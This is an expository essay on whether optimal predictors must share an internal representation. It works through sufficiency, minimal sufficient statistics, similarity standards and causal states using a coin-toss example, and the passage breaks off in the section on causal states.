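# Do all good predictors converge on the same internal representation of the world?

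## When do two predictors have the same representation?

A predictor is a system that takes an input and gives probabilities for an outcome not yet seen. For example, a weather model turns this morning's pressure readings into a 70% chance of rain, and a language model turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next word. A predictor's representation is the internal quantity it computes from the input and bases its prediction on. In a neural network, this is usually a list of numbers, the activations of one layer. Two predictors can give the same probabilities for every input and still compute quite different things along the way. This raises the question of whether good predictors must end up with the same representation, and what "same" means here.

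The question began in statistics. According to the annotated reading list *Sufficient Statistics*, R. A. Fisher noticed in 1920 that a summary of a data set can be as informative as the whole data set, and he named this property in 1922. In machine learning, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a bolder version in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They conjectured that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what humans intend, are interested in the question because they want to translate a machine's concepts into human ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents who agree on every prediction can be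 sure of such a translation, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, wonders whether an alien mind could "carve the world into concepts that ours cannot express".

The Platonic hypothesis claims that strong networks come to represent data alike, and that what they share reflects the world that produced the data. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object to inferring the second claim from the first, because philosophers usually require more of a representation than that it varies with something, and similarity between two networks does not settle what either network's internal states are about. Here "representation" has only its engineering sense, an internal encoding that a system uses.

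### Log loss and optimal prediction

Judging whether a predictor is good requires a score. One such score is log loss, which Levine calls surprise. It equals −log₂ q(y) bits, where q(y) is the probability the predictor gave to the outcome y that happened. A forecaster who gave heads a probability of 0.8 has a log loss of 0.32 bits if the coin lands heads and 2.32 bits if it lands tails. Developers train language models by reducing their average log loss on human writing.

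Suppose now that outcomes follow the probabilities p while the predictor gives q. On average it pays more than it would have paid by giving p, and the excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)], summed over the outcomes y.

If the true chance of heads is 0.8 and the forecast is 0.6, the excess is 0.13 bits per toss. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same distribution. Therefore only the true conditional probabilities of the outcome given the input minimize log loss, and an optimal predictor is one that outputs them. Two optimal predictors give the same output on every input that actually occurs, so any difference between them on those inputs must be internal.

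Under other scores, a predictor needs to distinguish fewer inputs. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the example of two inputs for which the chance of a "yes" is 0.55 and 0.95. If the score counts only right and wrong guesses, the best guess for both is "yes", so a predictor can treat them as the same, but under log loss it has to tell them apart. The paper also splits every predictor into a representation and a "head", the function that turns the representation into a prediction, a division used below.

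One more quantity measures how much the input can help at all. The mutual information between input X and outcome Y is the average KL divergence between the probabilities with the input known and the probabilities without it:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ), summed over the inputs x.

It is the number of bits that one variable tells, on average, about the other, and it is zero when the two are independent.

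### Four predictors for one coin

A coin's chance of heads, θ, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Someone tosses the coin three times, sees k heads, and asks for the probability of heads on the fourth toss. The probability density of θ is now proportional to θᵏ(1−θ)³⁻ᵏ, and the answer is the average of θ under that density, (k+1)/5. This is a case of Laplace's eighteenth-century rule, which Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt prove in *Laplace's Rule of Succession*: after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is (M+1)/(M+N+2). The naive forecast k/3 does far worse, because after three tails it gives heads a probability of 0, and its loss is infinite in the one case out of five where heads comes next.

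*Discrete Binary Distributions* (Rasmussen, 2016) compares two learners who have each seen a single head. The learner with a uniform prior assigns a probability of 2/3 to another head, while the learner who initially expected a roughly fair coin assigns 4/7. Only the first is optimal for the coin described here, because its θ is drawn uniformly.

| Heads seen (k) | Possible sequences | Probability of heads next | Log-odds of heads next |
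|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | TTT | 0.2 | −1.386 |
| 1 | HTT, THT, TTH | 0.4 | −0.405 |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | 0.6 | 0.405 |
| 3 | HHH | 0.8 | 1.386 |

We can build four predictors. The first stores the full sequence of tosses, and its head counts the H's, adds one and divides by five. The second stores only the count k. The third stores the probability itself, and its head outputs it unchanged. The fourth stores the log-odds z, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of heads to the chance of tails, and its head converts z to a probability with the logistic function 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ).

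All four predictors give the same forecasts in every case. Their average log loss is 0.846 bits per prediction, compared with 1 bit for someone who ignores the tosses and always answers one half. The difference, 0.154 bits, is the mutual information between the first three tosses and the fourth. But the predictors don't all hold the same thing in memory. The four possible counts are equally likely, so recording the count takes 2 bits on average, while recording the sequence takes 2.79. The extra 0.79 bits describe the order of the tosses, which doesn't improve the forecast.

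### Levels of sameness

The weakest useful standard is that two representations carry the same information: one can compute each from the other, whatever the formula. The count, the probability and the log-odds pass, because each is a one-to-one relabelling of the others. The full sequence fails. It yields the count, but nobody can recover HTT from the knowledge that one toss in three came up heads. So even by this lenient standard, optimal predictors can differ, if one of them keeps something idle. (The count is what statisticians call a minimal sufficient statistic, which every optimal predictor here has to contain in some form.)

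Requiring only that two representations carry the same information is a lenient standard. A predictor that stored 17 for no heads, −3 for one, 100 for two and 5 for three would meet it, if its output head used a lookup table to turn those numbers into predictions. Comparing the layout of representations, such as which inputs lie close together or in a line, requires a stricter test.

One such test is whether an invertible linear map relates the two representations, meaning that multiplying every vector in one by a fixed invertible matrix gives the corresponding vector in the other. Researchers usually subtract the average from each representation first, so that a shift of origin does not count as a difference. The count then becomes −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, and the probability becomes −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, which is the same list divided by five. The log-odds are not a multiple of the count,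 because their outer values are 3.42 times their inner ones, while the count's ratio is exactly 3, and multiplying by a constant does not change that ratio. The count and the log-odds are therefore not linearly related, even though they hold the same information and support the same forecasts.

A stricter test allows only rotation, reflection and a change of overall scale. When each predictor stores a single number, this test is equivalent to the linear test, since the only linear maps are multiplications. The tests can differ when each predictor stores two numbers. Suppose one optimal predictor stores the result of the first toss (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and the number of heads in the last two, while another optimal predictor stores the result of the first toss and the total number of heads. The matrix that converts one representation to the other adds the first coordinate to the second,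 which changes the relative distances between points. In the first predictor's representation, HTT is at (1, 0), one unit from TTT at (0, 0) and 1.41 from THT at (0, 1). In the other's, HTT is at (1, 1), 1.41 units from TTT and one from THT.

The slant has changed which sequences are neighbours. One last standard is that each item must have the same nearest neighbours in both representations. Rotation and scaling never change these neighbours, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) notes in its list of what each kind of map preserves. But two representations can also agree on neighbours without being linearly related. The probit, for example, is another scale for probabilities besides log-odds. It gives how many standard deviations along the bell curve one must go to reach a given probability. For the coin, the probit values are −0.842, −0.253,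 0.253 and 0.842. These are not a multiple of the log-odds, but ordering the other items by their distance from any given item produces the same order on both scales.

| Two optimal predictors store | Same information | Invertible linear map | Rotation and scale | Same neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sequence / count | no | no | no | no |
| count / probability | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| count / log-odds | yes | no | no | not quite* |
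| log-odds / probit | yes | no | no | yes |
| first toss and rest / first toss and total | yes | yes | no | no |

*On the count scale, one head is equally far from none and from two. On the log-odds scale it is closer to two.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey six families of transformation that researchers have chosen to ignore when comparing representations, starting with the reordering of neurons. They add that the choice depends on the case. If somebody has built word vectors with meaningful axes, such as one from "bright" to "dark", a rotation destroys the meaning of the axes and should count as a difference.

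### Which level the question is about

People who study neural networks have mainly disagreed about whether two representations count as the same when any invertible linear map relates them, or only when a rotation does. The argument for allowing any invertible linear map is that the network's weights can compensate for it. A layer usually multiplies its incoming activations by a matrix of weights, so transforming the activations and applying the inverse to the weights leaves the output exactly as it was. In the two-number coin predictors, for example, one head adds its two inputs and the other uses only the second, yet their forecasts agree. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) accordingly defines equivalent representations as linearly equivalent ones.

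Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued for the stricter standard. They proved that a measure which ignores all invertible linear maps becomes useless once a representation has at least as many coordinates as there are examples. In the coin example, if each of the four counts is given a vector of four numbers and the vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can carry them to any other such set. The linear test then counts all these arrangements as the same, so it tests only whether they contain the same information. Their other reason was that such a measure misses a similarity between trained networks. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on which directions are large.

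I find no single winner here would be too strong a reading, since the right level can vary even within one network.

Neither standard is right everywhere. Yao and colleagues point to the attention mechanism of a transformer, the design behind current language models, which compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector by taking their inner product. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every inner product unchanged, so the network computes the same function. The angles between keys can change, however, so they depend on the particular setting of the weights, not only on the function. Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular setting, whose angles are as real as its other properties, but they ask for evidence that the angles recur from one training run to the next.

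What the Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims also depends on which transformations are allowed when comparing representations. Huh and colleagues describe a representation by the inner products between its vectors and score two networks by how many nearest neighbours they share, which in practice ignores little more than rotation and scale. Yao and colleagues observe that if any invertible linear map is allowed, convergence on a small sample is almost automatic, and that if even a change of scale is forbidden, networks of different widths will generally fail to converge. They conclude that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies the allowed transformations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also finds no consensus on which "Platonic object" the networks are supposed to approach. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026)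 disputes the measurements themselves. According to Landau and Keren, many of the reported effects disappeared in this reanalysis after a correction for chance agreement, while some local similarity remained.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the same data does not by itself force two networks to have the same internal representation, so they also appeal to a bias of large networks towards simple solutions. The coin example supports the need for something beyond fitting the data. Minimising log loss rules out any predictor that confuses one head with two, but it does not determine whether a predictor stores the count or the log-odds, or whether it also remembers the order of the tosses.

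## What must every optimal predictor keep from its input?

An optimal predictor of the fourth toss must keep the number of heads in the first three tosses but can discard their order. The same distinction applies to other inputs and outcomes, and in the mid-twentieth century statisticians worked out how to find what a predictor must keep.

### Sufficient representations

Let X be the input, Y the outcome, and R = r(X) a representation, which is some function of the input. R is sufficient for predicting Y if

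P(Y | X = x) = P(Y | R = r(x)) for every input x that can occur.

A summary R of the input X is sufficient for predicting Y if somebody who knows only R can give the same probabilities for Y as somebody who knows all of X. *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* (Shalizi, 2003) instead defines sufficiency by mutual information, as I(R;Y) = I(X;Y). The two definitions are equivalent, and both imply that X and Y are independent given R.

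The count of heads passes this test because it carries all of the sequence's 0.154 bits about the fourth toss. A predictor that stored only the first toss would do best to forecast heads with probability 2/3 after heads and 1/3 after tails. The first toss carries only 0.082 bits about the fourth, so this representation is not sufficient, and the predictor's average log loss would be 0.072 bits higher than if it stored the count.

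Every optimal predictor has a sufficient representation. Its head receives only R, so two inputs with the same value of R get the same forecast. Because the predictor is optimal, that forecast equals the true conditional probabilities for both inputs, and learning which of the two occurred would not change those probabilities. Conversely, adding a head that outputs P(Y | R) to any sufficient representation produces an optimal predictor. An optimal predictor must therefore keep whatever all sufficient representations have in common.

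### The coarsest grouping that still predicts

Two inputs belong to the same group whenever they imply the same probabilities for the outcome. The eight sequences of three tosses form four groups: {TTT}, {HTT, THT, TTH}, {HHT, HTH, THH} and {HHH}. G(x) is the group that contains x. Shalizi proves three facts about this grouping, each in a few lines.

G is sufficient because the probability of an outcome given a group is a weighted average of its probabilities given each member of the group. Those probabilities are all equal, so the average is the same whatever the weights. For example, HTT, THT and TTH each imply a 0.4 chance of heads, so somebody who knows only that one of the three occurred should also answer 0.4.

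G is a function of every sufficient representation. Take any sufficient R and two inputs x₁ and x₂ with the same value of R. By the definition of sufficiency,

P(Y | x₁) = P(Y | R = r(x₁)) = P(Y | R = r(x₂)) = P(Y | x₂),

so x₁ and x₂ are in the same group. Each value of R therefore belongs to exactly one group, and a lookup table from values of R to groups recovers G. A sufficient representation that one can compute from every other sufficient representation is minimal sufficient.

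G is unique up to relabelling. If another representation M is also minimal sufficient, then M and G are functions of each other. Two inputs therefore have the same value of M exactly when they are in the same group, so M and G differ only in their labels for the groups.

With finitely many inputs, two minimal sufficient representations can disagree only on inputs that never occur. With continuous inputs, they can also disagree on a set of inputs whose total probability is zero.

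*Trimming the Independent Fat* (2017) defines the minimal sufficient statistic differently, as the sufficient statistic with the lowest entropy, meaning it takes the fewest bits on average to record. This definition picks out the same object because, by the second fact, any sufficient representation determines the group. Recording the representation therefore takes at least as many bits as recording the group, and the same number only if the representation is a relabelling of the group. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, calls the result the "Minimal Map Theorem".

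G is unique only under the most lenient standard of sameness, which requires representations to carry the same information. The count, the probability and the log-odds are all versions of G, and so is any code that gives each count a different number.

### How much more a predictor may keep

The proof sets a lower limit on what a predictor stores but no upper limit. In the coin example, there are 4,140 ways to sort the eight sequences into groups. A sufficient representation may split the four groups above but may not merge them. The two groups with a single member cannot be split. Each group of three can stay whole, separate into a pair and a single (in three ways), or break up completely, which makes five options. So 5 × 5 = 25 of the 4,140 sortings are sufficient. Log loss rules out the other 4,115 and gives all 25 the same score, although only one is minimal.

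Representations can vary even more when the input is richer. If the predictor also receives the time of day and the colour of the table, it can store those too. Sevetlidis states the general rule that adding any further function of the input to a sufficient representation leaves it sufficient. So nobody can tell from a predictor's forecasts alone whether its representation is minimal.

The notebook *Sufficient Statistics* calls a statistic "necessary" if one can compute it from every sufficient statistic. Whether the three tosses contained at least two heads is necessary but not sufficient. The count of heads is sufficient, so every necessary statistic for the coin must be a function of the count. Optimal predictors of the fourth toss must therefore share the count and whatever follows from it, but they need not share anything else.

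### Other losses need other groupings

All of this assumes log loss. Sevetlidis generalizes the definition to other losses by calling a representation good enough for a given loss if some head can use it to choose a best action for every input. What counts as an action depends on the loss. When each input has only one best action, the minimal representation groups inputs by their best action and is again unique up to relabelling.

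| Loss | Best action | Inputs that a predictor may merge |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong guess | Name the likeliest outcome | Those with the same likeliest outcome |
| Squared error | Report the mean | Those with the same mean |
| Log loss | Report all the probabilities | Those with the same probabilities |

A predictor that only has to name the more likely result of the fourth toss needs to distinguish two groups of sequences, those with at most one head and those with at least two. It is wrong 30% of the time, as often as a predictor that stores the number of heads. But if it must give probabilities using only those two groups, its best estimate for heads is 0.3 or 0.7, and its log loss is 0.881 bits, compared with 0.846 for the predictor that stores the count.

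In this example, an optimal predictor must distinguish the same four groups under squared error as under log loss, because the mean of a yes-or-no outcome is its probability. With three possible outcomes, the two losses can require different groups. Suppose one input makes the outcomes 0 and 2 equally likely and another always leads to 1. Both inputs have a mean outcome of 1, so an optimal predictor can merge them under squared error but must keep them separate under log loss.

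Sevetlidis computed the consequences in a small artificial example. The input has a sign and one of five levels, which together set the chance of a "yes" at ten different values between 0.05 and 0.95. When the head knows the true probabilities, a representation that stores only the sign makes as few classification errors as any other, but its log loss is 0.811 bits, against 0.727 for one that stores both sign and level. Adding an irrelevant third variable with seven values doesn't change the log loss. When Sevetlidis instead fitted the heads to 10,000 examples, the representation with the irrelevant variable did slightly worse, at 0.732 bits against 0.728, which Sevetlidis attributes to the head's having to estimate 70 probabilities instead of ten. Irrelevant detail can therefore make predictions worse while a predictor is still learning, even though it makes no difference at the optimum.

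Silva, Tobar and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Interplay between Information Loss and Operation Loss in Representations*, also find that classification requires less than sufficiency. They show that the error rate of a sequence of representations approaches its minimum if the best guess eventually adds no information about the outcome to what the representation already contains. This weaker condition is also necessary if the best guess is unique for almost every input.

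A task can have more than one minimal representation when best actions tie. Suppose the predictor sees only two tosses and has to guess the third. The chance of heads is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 after zero, one or two heads, so after one head both guesses are equally good. One optimal predictor can group one head with zero and guess tails for both, while another can group one head with two and guess heads for both. Each uses two groups, the fewest possible, but neither grouping can be computed from the other. Log loss avoids this problem because only the true probabilities minimize its expected value.

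### Why sufficient representations serve every loss

Different decisions require different distinctions among the coin sequences. Someone guessing the likelier side needs to know whether the sequence has at least two heads. A gambler who accepts a bet on heads only when its chance exceeds 0.7 needs to know whether the sequence has three heads, and one who accepts a bet on tails on the same terms needs to know whether it has none. A predictor that must serve all three people needs the exact number of heads.

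A sufficient representation serves these people and everyone else. Shalizi credits the general result to a 1954 book by David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick: whatever the loss function, some optimal predictor uses only a sufficient statistic. The reason is short. Given the input x, the expected loss of an action a is

Σ P(y | x) L(a, y), summed over the outcomes y,

where L(a, y) is the loss from action a when y happens. The input enters this formula only through the probabilities P(y | x). All the inputs in one group share those probabilities, so an action that is best for one of them is best for all. A representation that serves every loss must also be sufficient, since log loss is one of the losses it has to serve.

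*On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) proves a stronger comparison result, the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem. An experiment here is anything that produces data whose probabilities depend on an unknown quantity. Experiment A is at least as useful as experiment B, for every loss and every prior, exactly when adding noise to A's results is enough to imitate B's.

Suppose Ann has the full sequence of tosses and Ben has only the number of heads. Ann can get Ben's data by counting, and Ben can imitate Ann's by writing down a random order with the right number of heads. If there was one head, he picks HTT, THT or TTH with equal probability. His invented sequences have the same statistical relation to the coin's bias, and to the fourth toss, as Ann's real ones. Any decision rule Ann uses will therefore do equally well on average for Ben, even though he can't find out the real order. Van Rooyen also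 gives an approximate form of the theorem, in which the most Ben can lose is proportional to the error in his imitation and to the size of the losses at stake.

### When the probabilities themselves are unknown

The groups so far depend on the joint distribution of input and outcome, and so on the prior for the coin's bias θ. Rasmussen's two learners had different priors and made different forecasts after the same toss, yet both can forecast from the count alone. An older version of sufficiency explains this without a prior. It starts from a family of distributions for the data, one for each value of θ. A statistic T, which is a function of the data, is sufficient for the family if the distribution of the data given T is the same for every θ. Each sequence of three tosses with exactly one head has probability θ(1−θ)², so given one head, each of the three possible orders has probability 1/3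 for every θ.

For a Bayesian, who treats θ as a random quantity, this is a special case of predictive sufficiency, as *The Computational Structure of Spike Trains* (2010) notes: the outcome to predict is θ itself. Predicting θ can require more than predicting the next toss. Suppose the predictor sometimes sees two tosses and sometimes four. After one head in two, or two in four, the chance of heads next is one half, so for a single forecast the two cases can share a group. But the chance that the next two tosses both come up heads is 0.300 in the first case and 0.286 in the second, because four tosses are stronger evidence that the coin is close to fair. What a predictor must keep depends on the outcome as well as on the loss. (When the outcome is the entire future of a process, the groups go by the name of causal states.)

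In *Sufficiency and Statistical Decision Functions*, Bahadur (1954) justified the use of sufficient statistics in decision problems under quite general conditions. Bahadur (1955) supplied a converse in *A Characterization of Sufficiency*. Under structural conditions that many estimation problems satisfy, T is sufficient if and only if, for every decision rule, there is one based on T alone that does at least as well.

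### The likelihood-ratio construction

The names of Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé are attached to two results that are easy to run together. One of them constructs the minimal sufficient statistic for a family of distributions. Write f_θ(x) for the probability, or probability density, of the data x under θ. Put two data sets x and y in the same group whenever the ratio f_θ(x)/f_θ(y) does not depend on θ. For two coin sequences with j and k heads, the ratio is

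[θ/(1−θ)]^(j−k),

which is constant only if j = k. The groups are the four counts again.

This is the earlier grouping in another form. A Bayesian multiplies the prior by f_θ(x) and rescales the result so the probabilities add up to one. If f_θ(x) is the same multiple of f_θ(y) for every θ, the rescaling removes that multiple, and x and y lead to the same beliefs about θ from any prior.

The minimal statistic can merge two observations even when one is always more likely than the other, as long as the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every θ. Cavalcante and Patriota (2026), in *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, give an example with four possible observations, whose probabilities are θ/3, 2θ/3, (1−θ)/3 and 2(1−θ)/3. The second is always twice as likely as the first, so knowing which of the two occurred gives no information about θ, and the minimal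 statistic merges them. It merges the last two for the same reason. Cavalcante and Patriota use the example to refute a criterion that Johann Pfanzagl published in 1994, which can wrongly keep all four apart.

They also show that the textbook form of the ratio test does not hold in full generality, because a density is not quite unique: changing its value at a single point changes no probability. For example, the sum of two or more observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1 is sufficient. For each θ, we can set the density to zero at one data set, chosen so that every possible data set is used for some θ. (This is possible because the real line has as many points as a space of any higher dimension.) The distributions are unchanged, but for any two different data sets there is now a value of θ at which one density is zero and the other is not. No two different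 data sets pass the ratio test, so the test wrongly implies that the entire sample is minimal.

Cavalcante and Patriota repair the test by starting from a statistic already known to be sufficient and comparing ratios at only a countable list of values of θ. The statistic is minimal if it always takes the same value on data sets whose ratios are constant over that list. A countable list works because countably many sets of probability zero together have probability zero. The coin example doesn't need this repair, because every sequence has positive probability when θ is strictly between 0 and 1.

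The size of the minimal statistic varies greatly between families. For a coin it is one number, however many tosses there are. *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, works out the case of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails and an unknown centre. There the minimal sufficient statistic is the complete list of observations in order of size, so a predictor can discard only the order in which they arrived. Short summaries are the exception because, among families whose range of possible values does not depend on θ, a summary of fixed length can stay sufficient as the sample grows only if the distributions have a special form. According to *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, all but a limited number of the observations then enter the summary through sums.

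### The best-estimator theorem

The other result, usually called the Lehmann–Scheffé theorem, concerns estimates of θ. An estimator is unbiased if its average value equals θ for every θ. The first toss, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is an unbiased estimator of a coin's bias, though a very crude one. The share of heads, k/3, is also unbiased. The theorem requires a statistic T that is complete, which means that if a function g(T) has expected value zero under every θ, then g(T) is always zero (apart from cases of probability zero).

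The coin count is complete. The expected value of g(k) is

g(0)(1−θ)³ + 3g(1)θ(1−θ)² + 3g(2)θ²(1−θ) + g(3)θ³.

Suppose this is zero for every θ between 0 and 1. Dividing by (1−θ)³ and writing s for θ/(1−θ) gives

g(0) + 3g(1)s + 3g(2)s² + g(3)s³ = 0 for every positive s.

A cubic polynomial with any non-zero coefficient has at most three roots, and this one is zero at infinitely many points. So all its coefficients are zero, and so are g(0), g(1), g(2) and g(3).

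If T is complete, at most one unbiased estimator of θ uses only T. If there were two, their difference would have expected value zero under every θ, so by completeness it would always be zero. The MIT notes also prove the converse, that T is complete if every quantity that can be estimated without bias from T has only one unbiased estimator that uses only T.

The theorem then follows in two steps. First, any unbiased estimator can be replaced by its average over all data sets with the same value of a sufficient statistic T. Because T is sufficient, this average does not depend on the unknown θ. It is still unbiased, and its expected loss is no larger for any convex loss, such as squared error. Second, if T is also complete, every unbiased estimator leads to the same average, which must therefore be the best unbiased estimator. For the coin, averaging the first toss over the sequences with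 k heads gives k/3, as does averaging the second toss or the mean of the first two. The variance falls from θ(1−θ) for a single toss to θ(1−θ)/3.

This theorem makes the estimator unique as an output, but not the internal code of the system that computes it. A program that outputs k/3 may store the count, the log-odds or the full sequence. The best unbiased estimate also differs from the optimal forecast, which for a coin with a uniform prior is still (k+1)/5.

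### Complete statistics are minimal, but minimal ones may not be complete

Completeness bears on representations indirectly, because a complete sufficient statistic is also minimal (Bahadur's theorem). The proof is short when a minimal sufficient statistic M exists. Let T be complete and sufficient. M is a function of T because M is minimal, so we only need to show that T is a function of M. Let f(T) be any bounded function of T, and let g(M) be its average over all data sets with the same value of M. The function g does not depend on θ, because M is sufficient, and g(M) can be computed from T, because M is a function of T. The difference f(T) − g(M) is therefore a function of T with expected value zero under every θ, so by completeness it is always zero. Every bounded function of T is thus a function of M, which means that T is too.

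The full sequence of coin tosses is a sufficient statistic, but it is not complete. The first toss minus k/3 has expected value zero for every θ, yet it equals 2/3 after HTT. This is possible because the sequence also records the order of the tosses, which a sufficient statistic doesn't need.

The converse of Bahadur's theorem is false. Take n observations from the uniform distribution on the interval from θ to θ+1, for an unknown θ. The density of the sample is 1 if all the observations lie in the interval and 0 otherwise, so we can infer only that θ lies between the largest observation minus one and the smallest observation. Two samples allow the same values of θ exactly when they have the same smallest and largest observations, and these two numbers form the minimal sufficient statistic.

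The smallest and largest observations together form a minimal statistic, but not a complete one. On average the smallest lies 1/(n+1) above θ and the largest lies n/(n+1) above it, so the gap between them averages (n−1)/(n+1), whatever θ is. Subtracting this constant from the gap gives a function of the minimal statistic whose expected value is zero for every θ, though the function itself is not always zero. There are therefore also several unbiased estimators of θ. With the observations 5.2, 5.5 and 5.9, the smallest minus 0.25 gives 4.95 and the largest minus 0.75 gives 5.15. The average of these two estimators is also unbiased, and its variance is a third lower than that of either.

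An optimal predictor still has to store the gap, even though the gap's distribution is the same for every θ, because the gap determines how precisely the sample locates θ. In the example, the gap is 0.7, so θ must lie in a window 0.3 wide, between 4.9 and 5.2. If the three observations had spanned only 0.1, the window would have been 0.9 wide, and a forecast of the next observation would have to be more spread out. So in this family the minimal representation is unique up to relabelling, but more than one unbiased estimator can be based on it.

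The Cauchy family behaves in the same way. When six observations are sorted by size, the average of the second and fifth and the average of the third and fourth are both unbiased estimators of the centre, and both use only the minimal statistic. The MIT notes show that the first average has infinite expected squared error, while the second has finite error.

Completeness also depends on which values of θ are possible. If the coin's bias can only be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, the count is still minimal sufficient but no longer complete. The cubic above now has to equal zero at only those three points, and a non-zero cubic can do that. One solution is g(0) = −1, g(1) = 13/9, g(2) = −13/9 and g(3) = 1.

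### When no minimal sufficient statistic exists

Some families of distributions have no minimal sufficient statistic, and published examples date back to the 1950s. Bahadur proved that a minimal sufficient statistic always exists for a dominated family, one whose distributions all have densities with respect to a single common measure. The MIT notes include the proof, in terms of collections of events. Dominated families include all those on a countable set of outcomes and all those with ordinary probability densities on the real line, so the exceptions lie outside most of applied statistics.

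For example, suppose the data consist of one non-zero real number x, and let C be a set of positive numbers. For each c in C, the family contains a distribution that produces c or −c with equal probability. For each positive number d outside C, it contains two distributions, one that always produces d and one that always produces −d. If |x| is in C, the sign of x gives no information about which distribution produced it; otherwise, the sign is needed to identify the distribution.

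A statistic is sufficient if it drops the sign for finitely many members of C and otherwise keeps the observation intact. A minimal statistic would have to be a function of every such statistic, so it would drop the sign for every member of C. It would also have to keep the sign everywhere else. But if C is non-measurable, meaning too irregular for probability theory to assign it a probability, no admissible function does both. Every sufficient statistic then keeps the sign for some member of C where it could have dropped it, so there is always a slightly coarser sufficient statistic.

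This construction needs uncountably many distributions with no common measure. Van Rooyen works with finite sets throughout, arguing that a digital computer has only finitely many states. With finitely many inputs and a fixed joint distribution of input and outcome, the grouping by outcome probabilities always exists, and one could in principle find it by comparing inputs two at a time.

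## Is the memory of an optimal predictor over time unique?

To make one forecast after three tosses, an optimal predictor needs only the number of heads. If it keeps forecasting as new tosses arrive, every later forecast must also build on that memory, so it may need to remember more about the past.

### Equal forecasts can need different memories

The chance of heads next is 1/2 both after one head in two tosses and after two heads in four. Suppose a predictor stores only this probability, and the next toss is heads. The correct forecast is now 3/5 in the first case and 4/7 in the second, but the predictor has the same memory in both, so it must give the same forecast. If the two cases are equally common, its best forecast is 41/70, which loses about 0.0006 bits on that toss compared with an optimal predictor.

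Feng and Meng (2026) show in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* that if two histories leave a machine in the same state, they still do so after any common continuation. They illustrate the extra memory this can require with a machine that reports how many of the last n bits were ones. For n = 1,000, ten bits are enough to store the count. But to update it, the machine has to subtract the bit that is leaving the window, so it must still have that bit stored. Feng and Meng prove that for one source, in which each new bit is a noisy copy of the bit n steps earlier, keeping the count within a fixed average error takes a number of bits proportional to n.

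Systems that learn from examples have the same problem. *Prediction Is Not a Sufficient Memory State* (Jenkinson Alvarez, 2026) studies ridge regression, which fits a linear function to labelled examples while penalizing large weights. Suppose two learners have two input features each and have seen only labels of zero, so both predict zero for every input. The first learner's features have mostly had the same sign, and the second learner's have mostly had opposite signs. When each learner then sees the input (1, 0) with the label 1, both raise their first weight to 4/7, but the first learner's second weight falls to −2/7 while the second learner's rises to 2/7. The first learner's old examples are strong evidence that its two weights cancel out, so when one rises the other has to fall.

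A memory that held only the current weights would not distinguish the two learners. After the new example, a predictor using that memory would have an average squared error of at least 4/49 on the input (0, 1) over the two cases. With d features and one label, the current predictor takes d numbers to store, but Jenkinson Alvarez proves that learning exactly from the next example takes d + d(d+1)/2, provided the memory varies continuously with the data. For 100 features, that is 5,150 numbers instead of 100. The theorem concerns exact learning with real-valued inputs and does not rule out a much smaller memory that is nearly as good. For smooth convex losses that are not polynomials, no fixed number of stored values is enough if the features and labels can be any real numbers.

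### Causal states

A memory that supports every later forecast has to separate any two histories that differ in what they imply about the future at any distance. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, accordingly put two histories h and h′ in the same causal state when

P(next L outcomes | h) = P(next L outcomes | h′) for every length L.

This is the grouping by outcome probabilities from the previous section, with the whole future as the outcome. We can build it in stages, first grouping histories by their probabilities for the next outcome, then splitting the groups by their probabilities for the next two, and so on. For the coin of unknown bias, two stages are enough. The chance of heads next, together with the chance of another head after that, determines both the number of heads and the number of tails so far. The causal state is therefore this pair of counts.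 (Shalizi and Crutchfield let the past extend back forever. An endless record of tosses would reveal the coin's bias exactly, and the causal state would then be the bias itself.)

Causal states have a convenient property: the current state and the next outcome together determine the next state. With two heads and one tail, another head always leads to three heads and one tail. The general proof is short. Suppose h and h′ are in the same causal state and the outcome s follows each of them. For any later sequence w,

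P(w | h, then s) = P(s, then w | h) / P(s | h).

Both probabilities on the right concern the future of h, so they are the same for h′. Every w therefore has the same probability after both extended histories, which means they belong to the same causal state. A predictor can thus update its causal state without looking at the earlier outcomes again. Shalizi and Crutchfield use the term ε-machine for the causal states of a process together with the probabilities of moving between them.

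### Sufficiency, minimality and uniqueness

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states with every other way of sorting histories into groups. They assume that time moves in steps, that each outcome comes from a countable set, and that the statistics of the process do not change over time.

Their first theorem is that causal states are sufficient, meaning that no other grouping leaves less uncertainty about the next L outcomes, for any L. A grouping is a function of the past, so it can't forecast better than the whole past, and the causal state by definition gives the same probabilities as the whole past.

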